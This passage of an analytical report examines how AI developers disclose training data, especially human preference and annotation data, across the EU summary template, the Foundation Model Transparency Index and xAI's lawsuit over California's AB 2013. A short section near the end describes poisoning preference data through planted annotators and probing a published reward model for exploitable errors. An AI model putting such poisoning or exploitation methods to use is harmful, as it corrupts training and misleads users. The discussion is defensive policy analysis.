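In the section on synthetic data, OpenAI named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources. It added that it also uses specialised internal and third-party models, which may generate examples for purposes such as instruction following, reasoning and safety, but it did not say whether any model ranks or scores answers. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the judging people did and how much AI models did, or whether OpenAI used preference data for GPT-6 Astra at all. It almost certainly did, given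 how it has trained earlier models, but readers can infer this only if they already know that history.

As with its California filing, OpenAI could have copied the fuller description of human feedback from its own web page. The entry may well comply with the law anyway, since the template doesn't specify what the narrative must contain. The AI Office would have a much stronger case over the missing domain names, because the template specifies exactly what providers must list.

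### How other developers answered

In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared providers' yes-or-no answers about their data sources. The table combines his results for user data (Section 2.4) and synthetic data (Section 2.5) with OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra and the lab's grades from December.

| Model | User data | Synthetic data | Transparency | Usefulness |
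|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, from other products | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | Yes | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Bielik v3 11B (SpeakLeash) | No | Yes | B+ | C+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | No | Yes | B+ | B+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | No | No | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | No | No | B+ | A+ |

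Meta, OpenAI and xAI trained these models on their users' data, while the four developers with better grades did not. Training on user data is probably related to the lower grades, because companies with many users tend to be larger and use more kinds of data, so they have more fields to fill in. Their users also have more reason to want clear answers.

The question about synthetic data covers only data that the provider created or had someone create for it. A developer that downloaded a public dataset of answers written by another company's model would report it under public sources. A model may therefore have learned from AI-written text even if its developer answered "no" for synthetic data.

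Maynard's comparison has no column for Section 2.6, so it contains nothing about hired annotators. He covers public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic data, and describes these as the template's categories. Someone who relied on his dataset would not learn that the template asks about human-labelled data. The lab's combined grade for synthetic and other data hides the same information. Maynard's omission is understandable, since most readers of the summaries want to know about copyright or privacy.

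Even the basic answers are hard to compare. Google answered only three of the six questions in Maynard's table for Gemini 3 Pro, and Microsoft answered some yes-or-no questions in prose. A blank could mean "no" or that the provider skipped the question. Nobody outside the companies checks the answers, and a provider gives the same "yes" whether it used a thousand conversations or a billion.

The size bands reveal little about how models differ, since six of the 11 models in Maynard's July data were in the top band for text, including both Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Bria AI gave actual figures of up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images. The template does not prevent other developers from volunteering similar figures, including for annotators.

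Providers also publish their summaries in different places and formats, including PDFs, text files and an interactive web page. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all the summaries on one site, with an online form to guide providers through the fields. A form could reject summaries with unanswered questions, which would at least prevent blanks like Google's.

### Providers' explanations and the AI Office's response

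The companies have said little in public about their summaries. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not reply. The template had been available for about six months by then, and four developers with much smaller legal teams had completed it. xAI has addressed the narrower issue of copyright. It has not signed the part of the Code of Practice that covers opt-outs, but says in its summary that it respects opt-out signals directly.

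According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, the AI Office took a cooperative approach until August. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which showed that it expected providers to have used the grace period to prepare their documents. The office also opened a channel where companies that build products on other providers' models could report summaries that were too vague to help them.

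Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers about copyright, both those that had not published the training-data form and those that had not answered informal questions. A developer that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. Virkkunen did not name the developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they had been contacted.

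Virkkunen did not include publishing a vague summary among her reasons. A company that had published its form, such as OpenAI, might have received questions only if it had failed to answer earlier ones.

A request for information is not a ruling that a company broke the law, nor is a grade from the AI Accountability Lab. Neither Euractiv nor Mätzler, who was writing in December, reports a fine or a decision against a particular summary. The lab says in its methodology that low-quality summaries are "likely" to fall short of the duty, but its scoring is stricter than the law in that it treats the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers who disclose more. A provider could therefore complete every compulsory field properly and still lose points.

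Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules for the AI Office's cases that would give it five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation could see the case file only through outside advisers.

The questions reported so far concern copyright, security and, for the most advanced models, how companies reduce risks. Euractiv mentions none about annotators or preference data. OpenAI's 40 words on data that people create could therefore become the norm for Section 2.6 without the AI Office ever deciding whether they are enough.

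## How have developers scored on annotation and feedback in the Foundation Model Transparency Index?

The EU's template has no field for what annotators earn or which instructions they follow. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers on disclosing both since 2023. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI earned no points on annotation. IBM earned every available point, but only by stating that it had acquired no new data from people.

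### How the Index works

A team from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and several other universities produces the Index. It has 100 indicators, each scored zero or one. In 2025, 34 indicators covered the resources used to build a model (including annotation), 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its use after release. Each company is scored on one flagship model, such as Claude 4 or Llama 4 in 2025.

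Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They worked in four steps:

1. Seven companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote reports addressing each indicator. The Index team wrote reports on the other six from public documents.
2. Two team members independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.
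3. The team sent each company its draft scores. Companies clarified or corrected 18.9 answers on average and gained about 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.
4. The team fixed the final scores and published the reports.

The team also used an AI agent built on Claude to look for information for the six reports the team wrote itself. The agent was good at finding facts about a model's use but poor at finding facts about the resources behind it. On the resource indicators, it found more than the human researchers for at most one indicator per company, and less for up to eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because such facts are usually deep inside a few long documents.

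The published reports are easy to misread because, under each indicator, the company's answer comes first and a sample answer written by the Index team comes last, with no label to separate them. The sample answer on annotators' working conditions describes contractors in Kenya who earn 15,000 shillings a month. It appears even in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, where Meta's own answer is "Not disclosed". Someone who searched the reports for "Kenya" could wrongly conclude that every developer hired workers there at the same wage.

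### The indicators on annotators and user feedback

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. Seven of these covered "data labor", the Index's term for annotation and other human work on training data. The team reorganised the indicators in 2025, so the table matches old and new ones by subject.

| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people made or labelled data | Use of human labor | Part of "data acquisition methods" |
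| Who supplied the work | Employment of data laborers; third-party partners | New human-generated data sources |
| What the workers were told | Instructions for creating data | Instructions for data generation |
| Working conditions | Wages; geographic distribution; labor protections | Data laborer practices |
| Comments from users | Feedback mechanism; feedback summary | Feedback mechanisms |

The older editions had one more feedback indicator, on inquiries from governments, which has no close equivalent in 2025.

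To earn the 2025 point for human-generated data sources, a developer must name its five largest sources by volume, such as an in-house team or a contractor like Scale AI. To earn the point for instructions, it must disclose the instructions given to each of those sources. If a contractor manages the annotators, the developer should disclose what it told the contractor.

To earn the point for data laborer practices, a developer must disclose, for each source, the workers' pay in dollars or local currency, every country where at least 25% of them are located, and any labor protections. In the older editions, a developer that disclosed wages but not locations could earn one of two points, but it would now earn none.

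Under the 25% threshold, a developer never has to name more than four countries per source. For the coding part of its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, for example, NVIDIA could have named only the United States and left out India and Egypt, which together supplied over a third of the annotators. NVIDIA declined to take part in the 2025 Index.

The Index covers the middle levels of disclosure (suppliers, guidelines, location and pay). None of its indicators covers the number of annotators, how often they agreed or whether outsiders can use the reward model, so the Index omits some facts that would help a researcher judge the data's quality.

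The Index team scores feedback mechanisms separately from feedback used in training. A developer earns the point for feedback mechanisms by telling users how to submit comments or complaints and by publishing a summary of the main kinds it receives. It can meet these criteria without disclosing that it trains on human preferences. A single click can be both a complaint and training data, as with Claude's thumbs-down button. The team scores such training data under two other indicators, which cover the products the data came from and how the developer told users.

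The feedback indicator is one of seven on monitoring a model after release. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

### Where preference data fits

In its notes on data acquisition methods, the Index team explains how to classify preference data. When people choose between answers written by a model, the developer should report both human annotation and synthetic data. If the developer downloads a ready-made preference dataset, it should report a public dataset. The team's example, Alpaca, is a poor one because it contains instructions and answers but no preferences.

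For the landlord record, the model that wrote answers A and B would count as a synthetic source, and annotator 0417's employer would count as a source of human-generated data. The guideline on serious risks would fall under instructions, and the annotator's pay and country would fall under data laborer practices. These categories fit the record better than the EU template, where one sentence about "other" data can cover all of it.

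The limit of five sources came partly from conversations with companies. In earlier editions, developers had disclosed nothing on some subjects, so Wan and colleagues restricted several indicators to the largest sources and were lenient about how companies ranked them.

The ranking is within each type of data, which matters when one type is much smaller than another. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, used 4 trillion tokens of text for pre-training and 20 million preference pairs, according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. If each pair were 1,000 tokens long, the pairs would total 20 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the pre-training text. They would be too small to stand out in a ranking of all the data, but the people who judged them could easily be among the five largest sources of human-generated data. The EU's 3% rule, by contrast, measures a public preference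 dataset against all the public text a provider used.

The Index has the same weakness as the EU rule when a developer downloads its preference data. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists IBM's five largest public datasets as FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, IBM's own crawled data and two collections of code. A preference dataset would almost certainly be too small to appear on such a list. IBM links to a longer list of its training data elsewhere in the report, but to earn a different point.

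Volume is also an imperfect guide to annotators' importance. If five contractors each supplied a million routine comparisons and a small team of doctors supplied 5,000 on medical safety, the doctors would rank sixth and the developer could leave them out.

### Earning a point without describing any annotators

A developer can earn points on annotation without describing any annotators. Stating that it acquired no new human-generated data satisfies all three indicators, and stating that it doesn't know its annotators' working conditions satisfies the indicator on data laborer practices.

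The first rule is reasonable because a developer with no annotators has no wages to report, and outsiders learn more from a plain "no" than from silence. But the rule also makes it easy to earn full marks by using AI feedback. A company that replaced all its annotators with an AI judge could truthfully report that it had acquired no human-generated data, even though human work went into the judge.

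IBM comes close to this. It used its own models and models from Mistral and Microsoft to generate data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those models may well have learned from human preferences, but IBM's answer covers only the data it acquired. IBM also named Scale as a supplier of licensed data but did not explain what it bought. If it licensed an existing set of labelled examples, people labelled them, but the data were not "new" in the Index's sense because nobody made them specifically for IBM's model.

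The rule on ignorance is harder to defend, because a developer that never asks its contractor about wages can earn the same point as one that publishes them. Wan and colleagues introduced the rule to show where developers depend on others for information, and their general policy is to award the point if the developer names the other party. Writer earned the point by stating that it was not aware of the practices of the third parties whose employees had created its data, without naming any of them. The notes for this indicator don't require a name, so the score is consistent with the indicator but falls short of the general policy.

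A developer can also get a point without disclosing the information if a contract forbids disclosure, mainly on licensed data. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, AI21 answered two indicators with the same sentence, saying its contracts did not allow it to disclose its data suppliers' names or what it paid them. The Index team awarded the point for compensation but not the one for sources. Anthropic, which called its licensing payments proprietary, did not get the compensation point because it had not claimed that a contract prevented disclosure.

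Wan and colleagues say they generally accept a contractual ban on disclosure as a reason for withholding information if the developer explains the ban clearly. AI21's lost point suggests that such a ban would not excuse withholding the name of an annotation contractor. Even for payments, the rule is odd because a developer helps write its own contracts and could ask for a confidentiality clause.

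### Results for annotation in 2025

The table shows the final scores of eight developers on the three annotation indicators.

| Developer | Sources | Instructions | Labor practices | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | It acquired no new human-generated data. |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 1 | An in-house team in Israel, a pay range and a summary of instructions |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 1 | A summary of instructions; it did not know the working conditions. |
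| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | In-house teams and unnamed vendors; some labor protections |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing that earned a point |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing that earned a point |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing that earned a point |

Together, these eight developers earned eight of a possible 24 points. Three of those points went to IBM for having no new human data, and one went to Writer for not knowing about working conditions. The other four were for information about annotation, and AI21 earned three of them.

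Annotation is part of a group of 12 indicators on how developers acquire data. Developers scored 31% on average across the group. IBM earned all 12 points, AI21 earned 11 and Writer earned seven. Google and Meta earned four each, Anthropic three, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek two each. OpenAI earned one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none.

AI21 gave the fullest account of its annotators. Its team members earn between $60,000 and $150,000 a year, depending on their role. The range is so wide that it probably includes managers or engineers as well as people who rate answers, and it doesn't show what a typical annotator earns. AI21 mentioned benefits but no specific labor protections, and still received the point.

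AI21 tells its evaluators to look for bias, toxicity, misinformation, contradictions, outdated facts and errors. When an answer is poor, the evaluators write a better one for later training. They also compare each new version of the model with the previous one. The Index team noted that AI21 had not provided the exact instructions but awarded the point because the description was detailed.

Writer's annotators ranked answers by helpfulness, factual accuracy and how well they matched the user's intent. They received training and comments on their early work. Writer also employed medical and legal experts for tasks such as rewriting doctors' notes in plain language. Although Writer knew how its annotators were trained and instructed, it did not know their pay or location. It did not earn the point for sources because it listed web pages and licensed business documents as "new human-generated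 data" instead of naming the people or firms who did the annotation.

Neither AI21 nor Writer disclosed which quality annotators should prioritize when two conflict. For the landlord question, answer A is more direct and answer B is more cautious, and a reader of either company's summary could not work out which one an annotator should choose. InstructGPT and Llama 2 showed that developers can set nearly opposite priorities, which a list of desirable qualities does not reveal.

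Anthropic got no credit for instructions it had published. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's earlier research on human feedback contains detailed instructions, but it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them for its main sources. This decision is reasonable, since old instructions could mislead readers about a new model. But it means Anthropic scored lower on this point than AI21 and Writer, even though those companies only summarized their current instructions.

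Anthropic also fell short on labor practices, although it disclosed more about protections than AI21 did. Its standard contract obliges crowd-work vendors to meet minimum expectations for workers' wellbeing, and the Index team found "significant information" on this. Anthropic received no credit for it, however, because it did not disclose how much workers are paid. The company promised to use only platforms that believe in "fair and ethical compensation" but gave no amount.

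Meta answered "Not disclosed" to all three annotation indicators and to both on synthetic data. In describing how it acquired data for Llama 4, Meta mentions public and licensed data and information from its own products, but no annotators. The only sign of annotation for Llama 4 in Meta's answers on training data and computing is a passage, copied from the model card, saying that Meta used its own infrastructure for "fine-tuning, quantization, annotation, and evaluation".

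The point for disclosing data acquisition methods is a poor measure of how open developers are about using people to produce or label data. Meta earned it with an answer that does not mention human labelling. OpenAI did not earn it, even though Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes a passage about data from "human trainers". OpenAI later used the same vague phrase in its California filing.

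### Who discloses more

IBM, Writer and AI21, which all sell mainly to other businesses, scored highest overall in the Index, with 95, 72 and 66 points. Companies of this kind earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build a model. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances about a model's data because they take on some of its risks when they build on it. People who chat with a model for free have less use for such details.

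The difference suggests that developers can disclose more about their data, including facts that larger companies keep confidential, when buyers care. But having business customers can't fully explain the difference, since Amazon also sells its models to businesses and scored 39.

Developers that release a model for anyone to download do not necessarily disclose much about their annotators. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released their flagship models this way and scored 31, 26 and 32 overall. Outsiders can run and modify such a model, but they cannot learn from it what annotators were paid.

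A Chinese developer could follow China's annotation rules and still score zero on annotation and feedback, because the Index measures only what a company makes public.

### Why scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

In 2023 the index team searched for public information itself and found every company opaque about data labor. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same indicators but asked the companies to submit reports. In these reports, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of the rise in scores.

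Human labor was one of the three areas with the most new information, but much of that information came from companies stating that they used no human labor. In 2023, such a company would have scored no points in this area if it had not mentioned annotators. The statements were useful, but they revealed nothing about the annotators that other companies used.

The fall of 17 points in 2025 has several causes, and only some involve companies becoming more secretive.

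Only nine indicators are unchanged. The team wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often with stricter requirements. For example, it combined wages, location and protections into a single point.

The change in companies explains roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the Index and averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49, about 6 points less than in 2024.

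The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those that left it to the Index team averaged 25. The difference was especially large on indicators about the resources used to build a model. On 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored.

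Some of that difference reflects how open the companies are in general. Wan and colleagues compared scores on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable model weights. Companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 of the six points, against 3.5 for the others. Not writing a report therefore seems to lower a company's score, but secretive companies are also less likely to write one.

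The clearest evidence of a real decline is that developers stopped disclosing information they had previously shared, including information about annotation. In 2024, Meta earned credit for describing its instructions for creating data in the Llama 2 paper. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and disclosed no instructions. Meta also stopped disclosing the stages of training and their objectives, so outsiders have less information about whether and where it used human preferences.

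Even AI21 Labs, a high-scoring company, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company reported 1.2 trillion tokens, a figure it had disclosed specifically for the Index. When the Index team asked again in 2025, AI21 gave the number of parameters in its model instead and lost the point.

IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The 2025 paper lists Meta's total as both 28 and 31, and Anthropic's as both 43 and 46. The higher figures must be final, because only they produce the published average of 40.69.

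Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The headline is fair for most of the companies scored in both years, since seven of the nine lost points. But the 17-point fall greatly overstates how much a typical company changed.

### Weaknesses of the scores

The Index team judges whether an answer contains enough information, but does not investigate whether it is true. Some answers about human annotation are hard to reconcile with other answers in the same report. Writer listed public, licensed and synthetic data as its ways of acquiring data, with no mention of annotation, but later described several groups of annotators. AI21 also left annotation out of its list, then named an in-house annotation team. Both companies earned the points for their lists and for later describing the instructions given to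 annotators.

Another problem is that companies can copy the sample answers. The team's sample on synthetic data describes one model that writes instruction data and another that writes "candidate responses that humans select between". AI21 submitted this sentence almost word for word, inserting the names of its own models. The sentence may well be accurate, since many developers train models this way, but it is weaker evidence than a description in AI21's own words, because a company could submit it without checking what its engineers had done. Wan and colleagues mention that IBM's answers also closely follow the samples' format, and they say the samples made companies' answers easier to compare.

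Every indicator also counts equally. All 13 companies earned a point for publishing their terms of use, which they need for legal reasons anyway. That point counts as much as the one for disclosing annotators' pay, countries and protections together. The AI Accountability Lab avoids this problem by weighting the questions it uses to grade EU summaries.

The team cut the data-labor indicators from seven to three, so annotation now affects a company's total score less. A developer that disclosed everything about its annotators could gain 7 points in 2024, but only 3 from the equivalent indicators in 2025. By comparison, AI21 gained 19 points by clarifying its draft report. A company that wants a better ranking therefore has little reason to start with annotation, especially if it considers the information sensitive.

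All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial disclosures. Anthropic and Meta both scored zero on the same three indicators, although Anthropic disclosed that it uses in-house teams and outside vendors, and published standards for those vendors. The answers are therefore a better guide to annotation practices than the scores.

The researchers also have connections, disclosed in the paper, to the companies and rules they study. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, and Wan and colleagues state that all scores were final by then and that he did no further work on the project. Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, helped write the EU's Code of Practice. The published reports are a useful safeguard because outsiders can compare each score with the answer and the team's reasons for it.

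### The next edition and the EU summaries

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so a citation dated 2026 may refer to the 2025 results.

Wan and colleagues expect the EU's public summaries to raise scores in the next edition. They matched their indicators to the template's categories of data, and providers must now answer questions about each category. For example, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra would probably earn the point for data acquisition methods that the company missed in 2025.

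The summaries are unlikely to help much with annotation. For instance, OpenAI's reference to unnamed "vendors" would not satisfy the indicator on sources. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 Index influenced the AI Act's transparency requirements, but a developer can comply with the EU's rules and still score zero on all three annotation indicators.

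## Can preference data be disclosed without exposing secrets or people?

In the 2025 Transparency Index, Anthropic acknowledged withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators, Google on 30 and Amazon on 33. Anthropic gave the same reason for all 27, that the information is "proprietary" and the company withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Wan and colleagues, who collected the companies' reasons, quote none from Amazon.

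Google gave more specific reasons for some indicators. On training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material for a model to learn from. It wrote that exact figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if they also knew the model's architecture and had a summary of its training data.

None of these reasons is specific to annotation, though several could apply to it. The reasons that Wan and colleagues report do not include privacy, which is probably the best reason to withhold some preference records.

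### Trade secrets and copying by rivals

A preference record may well be worth more to a rival than a web page, because the rival can crawl the web itself but cannot get another company's comparisons that way. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per human preference, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would have cost $1.4 million to $14 million. A rival with those records could train its own reward model on them and save that money.

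Guidelines are even easier to copy. A developer may have spent years revising them, but a rival could give them to its own annotators the day after they were disclosed. A rival that had the reward model could score its own model's answers without collecting any judgments.

Google's point about combining facts also applies here. Suppose a developer reports 900 annotators, an average of 200 hours each and average pay of $25 an hour. Each figure reveals little on its own, but a reader can multiply them to find that the developer spent $4.5 million on annotators' pay. The developer could avoid this by leaving out the hours.

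There are good replies to much of this. Rivals can already learn from a finished model by training on its answers to thousands of questions, or by using it to judge other answers, although developers' terms usually forbid this. Hundreds of annotators have read the guidelines, and suppliers may work for several competing developers at once. Confidentiality agreements can preserve legal protection for a trade secret, but a document that so many people have read is hard to keep secret in practice.

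Preference data also lose value with age, which is why Meta kept collecting new comparisons for Llama 2. A developer that published its records after two years would give away less than one that published them with the model. The case for secrecy is strong for current records and reward models, but much weaker for the number of annotators or the countries they live in.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

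xAI has set out the trade-secret argument in detail in its lawsuit against California's AB 2013. In January 2026 it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains three constitutional claims.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them include trade secrets. It argues that a secret's value lies in keeping others out, so forced publication destroys the property, and that California offers no compensation. For example, it says many developers get legal data from the courts' own websites,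 but a developer that also uses a less obvious source has an advantage until its rivals find out.

The First Amendment's limits on compelled speech cover facts as well as opinions. xAI argues that AB 2013 should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. It also argues that consumers care how a model performs and that only competitors have the expertise to use facts about datasets.

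**Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages.

In a footnote to the motion, xAI says the "high-level, limited disclosure" it had already published reveals no trade secrets. This weakens the case because it accepts that some summary is possible without giving secrets away. xAI fears that California will demand more.

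Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning on the other claims. He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data. On vagueness, he thought the law's list of items was probably clear enough.

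That article's headline is a little too strong. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, but not a likelihood. He added that evidence might still show that the summaries are of limited use to consumers.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, and the proceedings before Bernal are on hold, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California answered that xAI had not identified a single secret it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

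Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute has filed a brief supporting California. The institute wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that make companies disclose accurate information about their products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection, so the constitutional questions could remain open for years.

### What the lawsuit means for a wider mandate

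Bernal's reasoning would best support a duty to disclose facts that help people choose a model, such as which languages its annotators speak. Requiring disclosure of annotators' pay is harder to justify this way. Bernal noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial state interest, so a state would probably need another reason, such as protecting workers.

A requirement to disclose annotation guidelines could be even harder to defend in court. xAI relies on a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their content-moderation policies. Annotation guidelines resemble such policies because both can contain a company's views on how to treat contested subjects. Bernal also found nothing in AB 2013 to suggest that California wanted to influence what models say. If a state demanded guidelines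 to expose political bias, its lawyers might find it harder to argue that it had no such aim.

A developer ordered to publish its reward model could make a stronger property claim than xAI did, because it could identify exactly what it would lose. A law that let only a regulator read the material would avoid much of this problem. It would also largely answer xAI's complaint that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

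These points concern American law. In the EU, the Commission has already balanced openness against trade secrets in the template for public summaries.

### Privacy of annotators and users

Replacing an annotator's name with a number does not make the records anonymous. If annotator 0417 judged hundreds of answers about religion, abortion and immigration, the number would link all those choices, and a colleague might recognise the annotator's writing style in the reasons given for them. Statistics about annotators can also identify people. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference were so concentrated in the United States that the groups in some other countries were probably very small. Breaking down a small group by age and gender could identify one person.

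Users have even more at stake. A real tenant might mention an address, an illness or the landlord's name. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but a neighbour may still recognise someone from the remaining details. A user who lets a company train on a conversation has not agreed to let everyone read it, and the company can't take the records back once others have downloaded them.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by commissioning prompts for publication or using conversations that people have already made public. NVIDIA took most of the prompts for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset, from a collection of chats that users had shared. But such prompts may differ from what people ask in private, so the released records could be a poor guide to the data used to train a commercial model.

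For pay and location, a developer can simply give ranges and merge any group of fewer than, say, ten people into a larger one. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold individual records from the public, but not the typical wage of 900 annotators.

### Legal liability and supplier contracts

Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing their training data, and they mention Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of one such case. Preference data carry less of this risk because models and paid workers write much of the text, but they carry other risks. A user who came to harm could cite as evidence a guideline that favoured engaging answers over cautious ones. Pay figures could support a claim under labour law, and records could show that a developer had trained on a competitor's output in breach of the competitor's terms.

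A company's wish to avoid responsibility for unlawful conduct is a poor reason to protect secrecy. Courts can also order a developer to hand over documents during a case, so secrecy may only delay disclosure. A better objection to disclosure is that developers could be sued for honest mistakes in complicated figures. To avoid this, they might write as vaguely as possible, as many already do in their EU summaries. A mandate could reduce this risk by accepting estimates and giving developers time to correct errors.

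Contracts can also prevent disclosure. A supplier may require customers to keep its name, its prices and how it recruits specialists secret. A developer that discloses this information voluntarily could have to pay damages, but confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. Lawmakers could give companies time to renegotiate older contracts.

The supplier may be the only one that knows what annotators earn, so a mandate would have to require developers to get pay figures from their suppliers.

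### Poisoning and gaming the reward model

Someone who knew which platform a developer used could try to poison the developer's preference data by applying for work there, studying the guidelines to pass the quality checks, and then consistently favouring answers that promoted a product or contained a hidden error. Users could try something similar with the thumbs-up button.

Disclosure after training cannot change the records already used, but it could help an attacker prepare for the next batch. That risk is a reason to withhold the supplier's name while work continues and to keep hidden test questions out of published guidelines, but hardly a reason to withhold the number of annotators or how often they agreed. Developers need defences even if they disclose nothing, because annotators already know the platform and the guidelines.

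Publishing a reward model would create a different danger. An outsider could generate thousands of harmful answers, score them all and look for ones the reward model wrongly favoured. The main model might have learned the same mistakes. Researchers could also find and report these errors, but a developer can't correct a copy that someone has already downloaded. If researchers ran their tests on the developer's computers, the developer could record each query and block suspicious ones.

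Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google cite security to justify withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the Index's point on that topic. Whether a disclosure exposes secrets therefore depends more on its level of detail than on its subject.

### Cost and constant change

xAI says that compliance with AB 2013 could require it to locate, catalogue and summarise the datasets behind every model it has released, and that this becomes more expensive as models age. For preference data, the burden could be heavy if a developer had to update its disclosure with every weekly batch. One company that declined to join the 2025 Transparency Index told the team it was too busy to write a report.

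But developers should already have much of this information. xAI also told the court that it limits each employee to the datasets that person needs and ends access when a project no longer requires it, which would be hard to do without keeping track of its current datasets. A developer also needs to know which suppliers to pay and which guideline version annotators are using. It could report these facts once per model release, with a single total covering all batches.

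Disclosure for older models is a more reasonable concern, because staff leave, contracts end and nobody may have recorded where the annotators lived. A mandate that applied only to new data would let developers collect this information as they went, at much lower cost.

### Defining preference data when models do the judging

AI feedback makes it hard to decide what a disclosure mandate should cover. If the law applied only to human comparisons, a developer could avoid it by switching to an AI judge. But if it covered every human judgment that influenced the model, the developer might have to investigate the history of an AI judge made by another company. Rubrics, graders and specialist models make the boundary even less clear.

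A dataset of preferred and rejected answers may contain no judgments of individual answers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) created much of the preference data for its Olmo 3 model by pairing answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one and labelling the stronger model's answers as preferred, so nobody needed to compare them.

A law could deal with this by requiring developers to disclose how they decided which answers to reinforce. Developers would report the share of decisions that came from people, AI judges, programs and fixed rules like Ai2's. For people, they would describe the annotators and guidelines. For an AI judge, they would name the model and publish the principles it applied, but they would not have to trace that model's training. Some human influence would go unreported, but a company could not avoid disclosure simply by changing methods.

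### What developers have already released

Several organisations have published preference data, so full release is clearly possible in some circumstances.

| Release | Size and contents | Licence | What the publisher left out |
|---|---|---|---|
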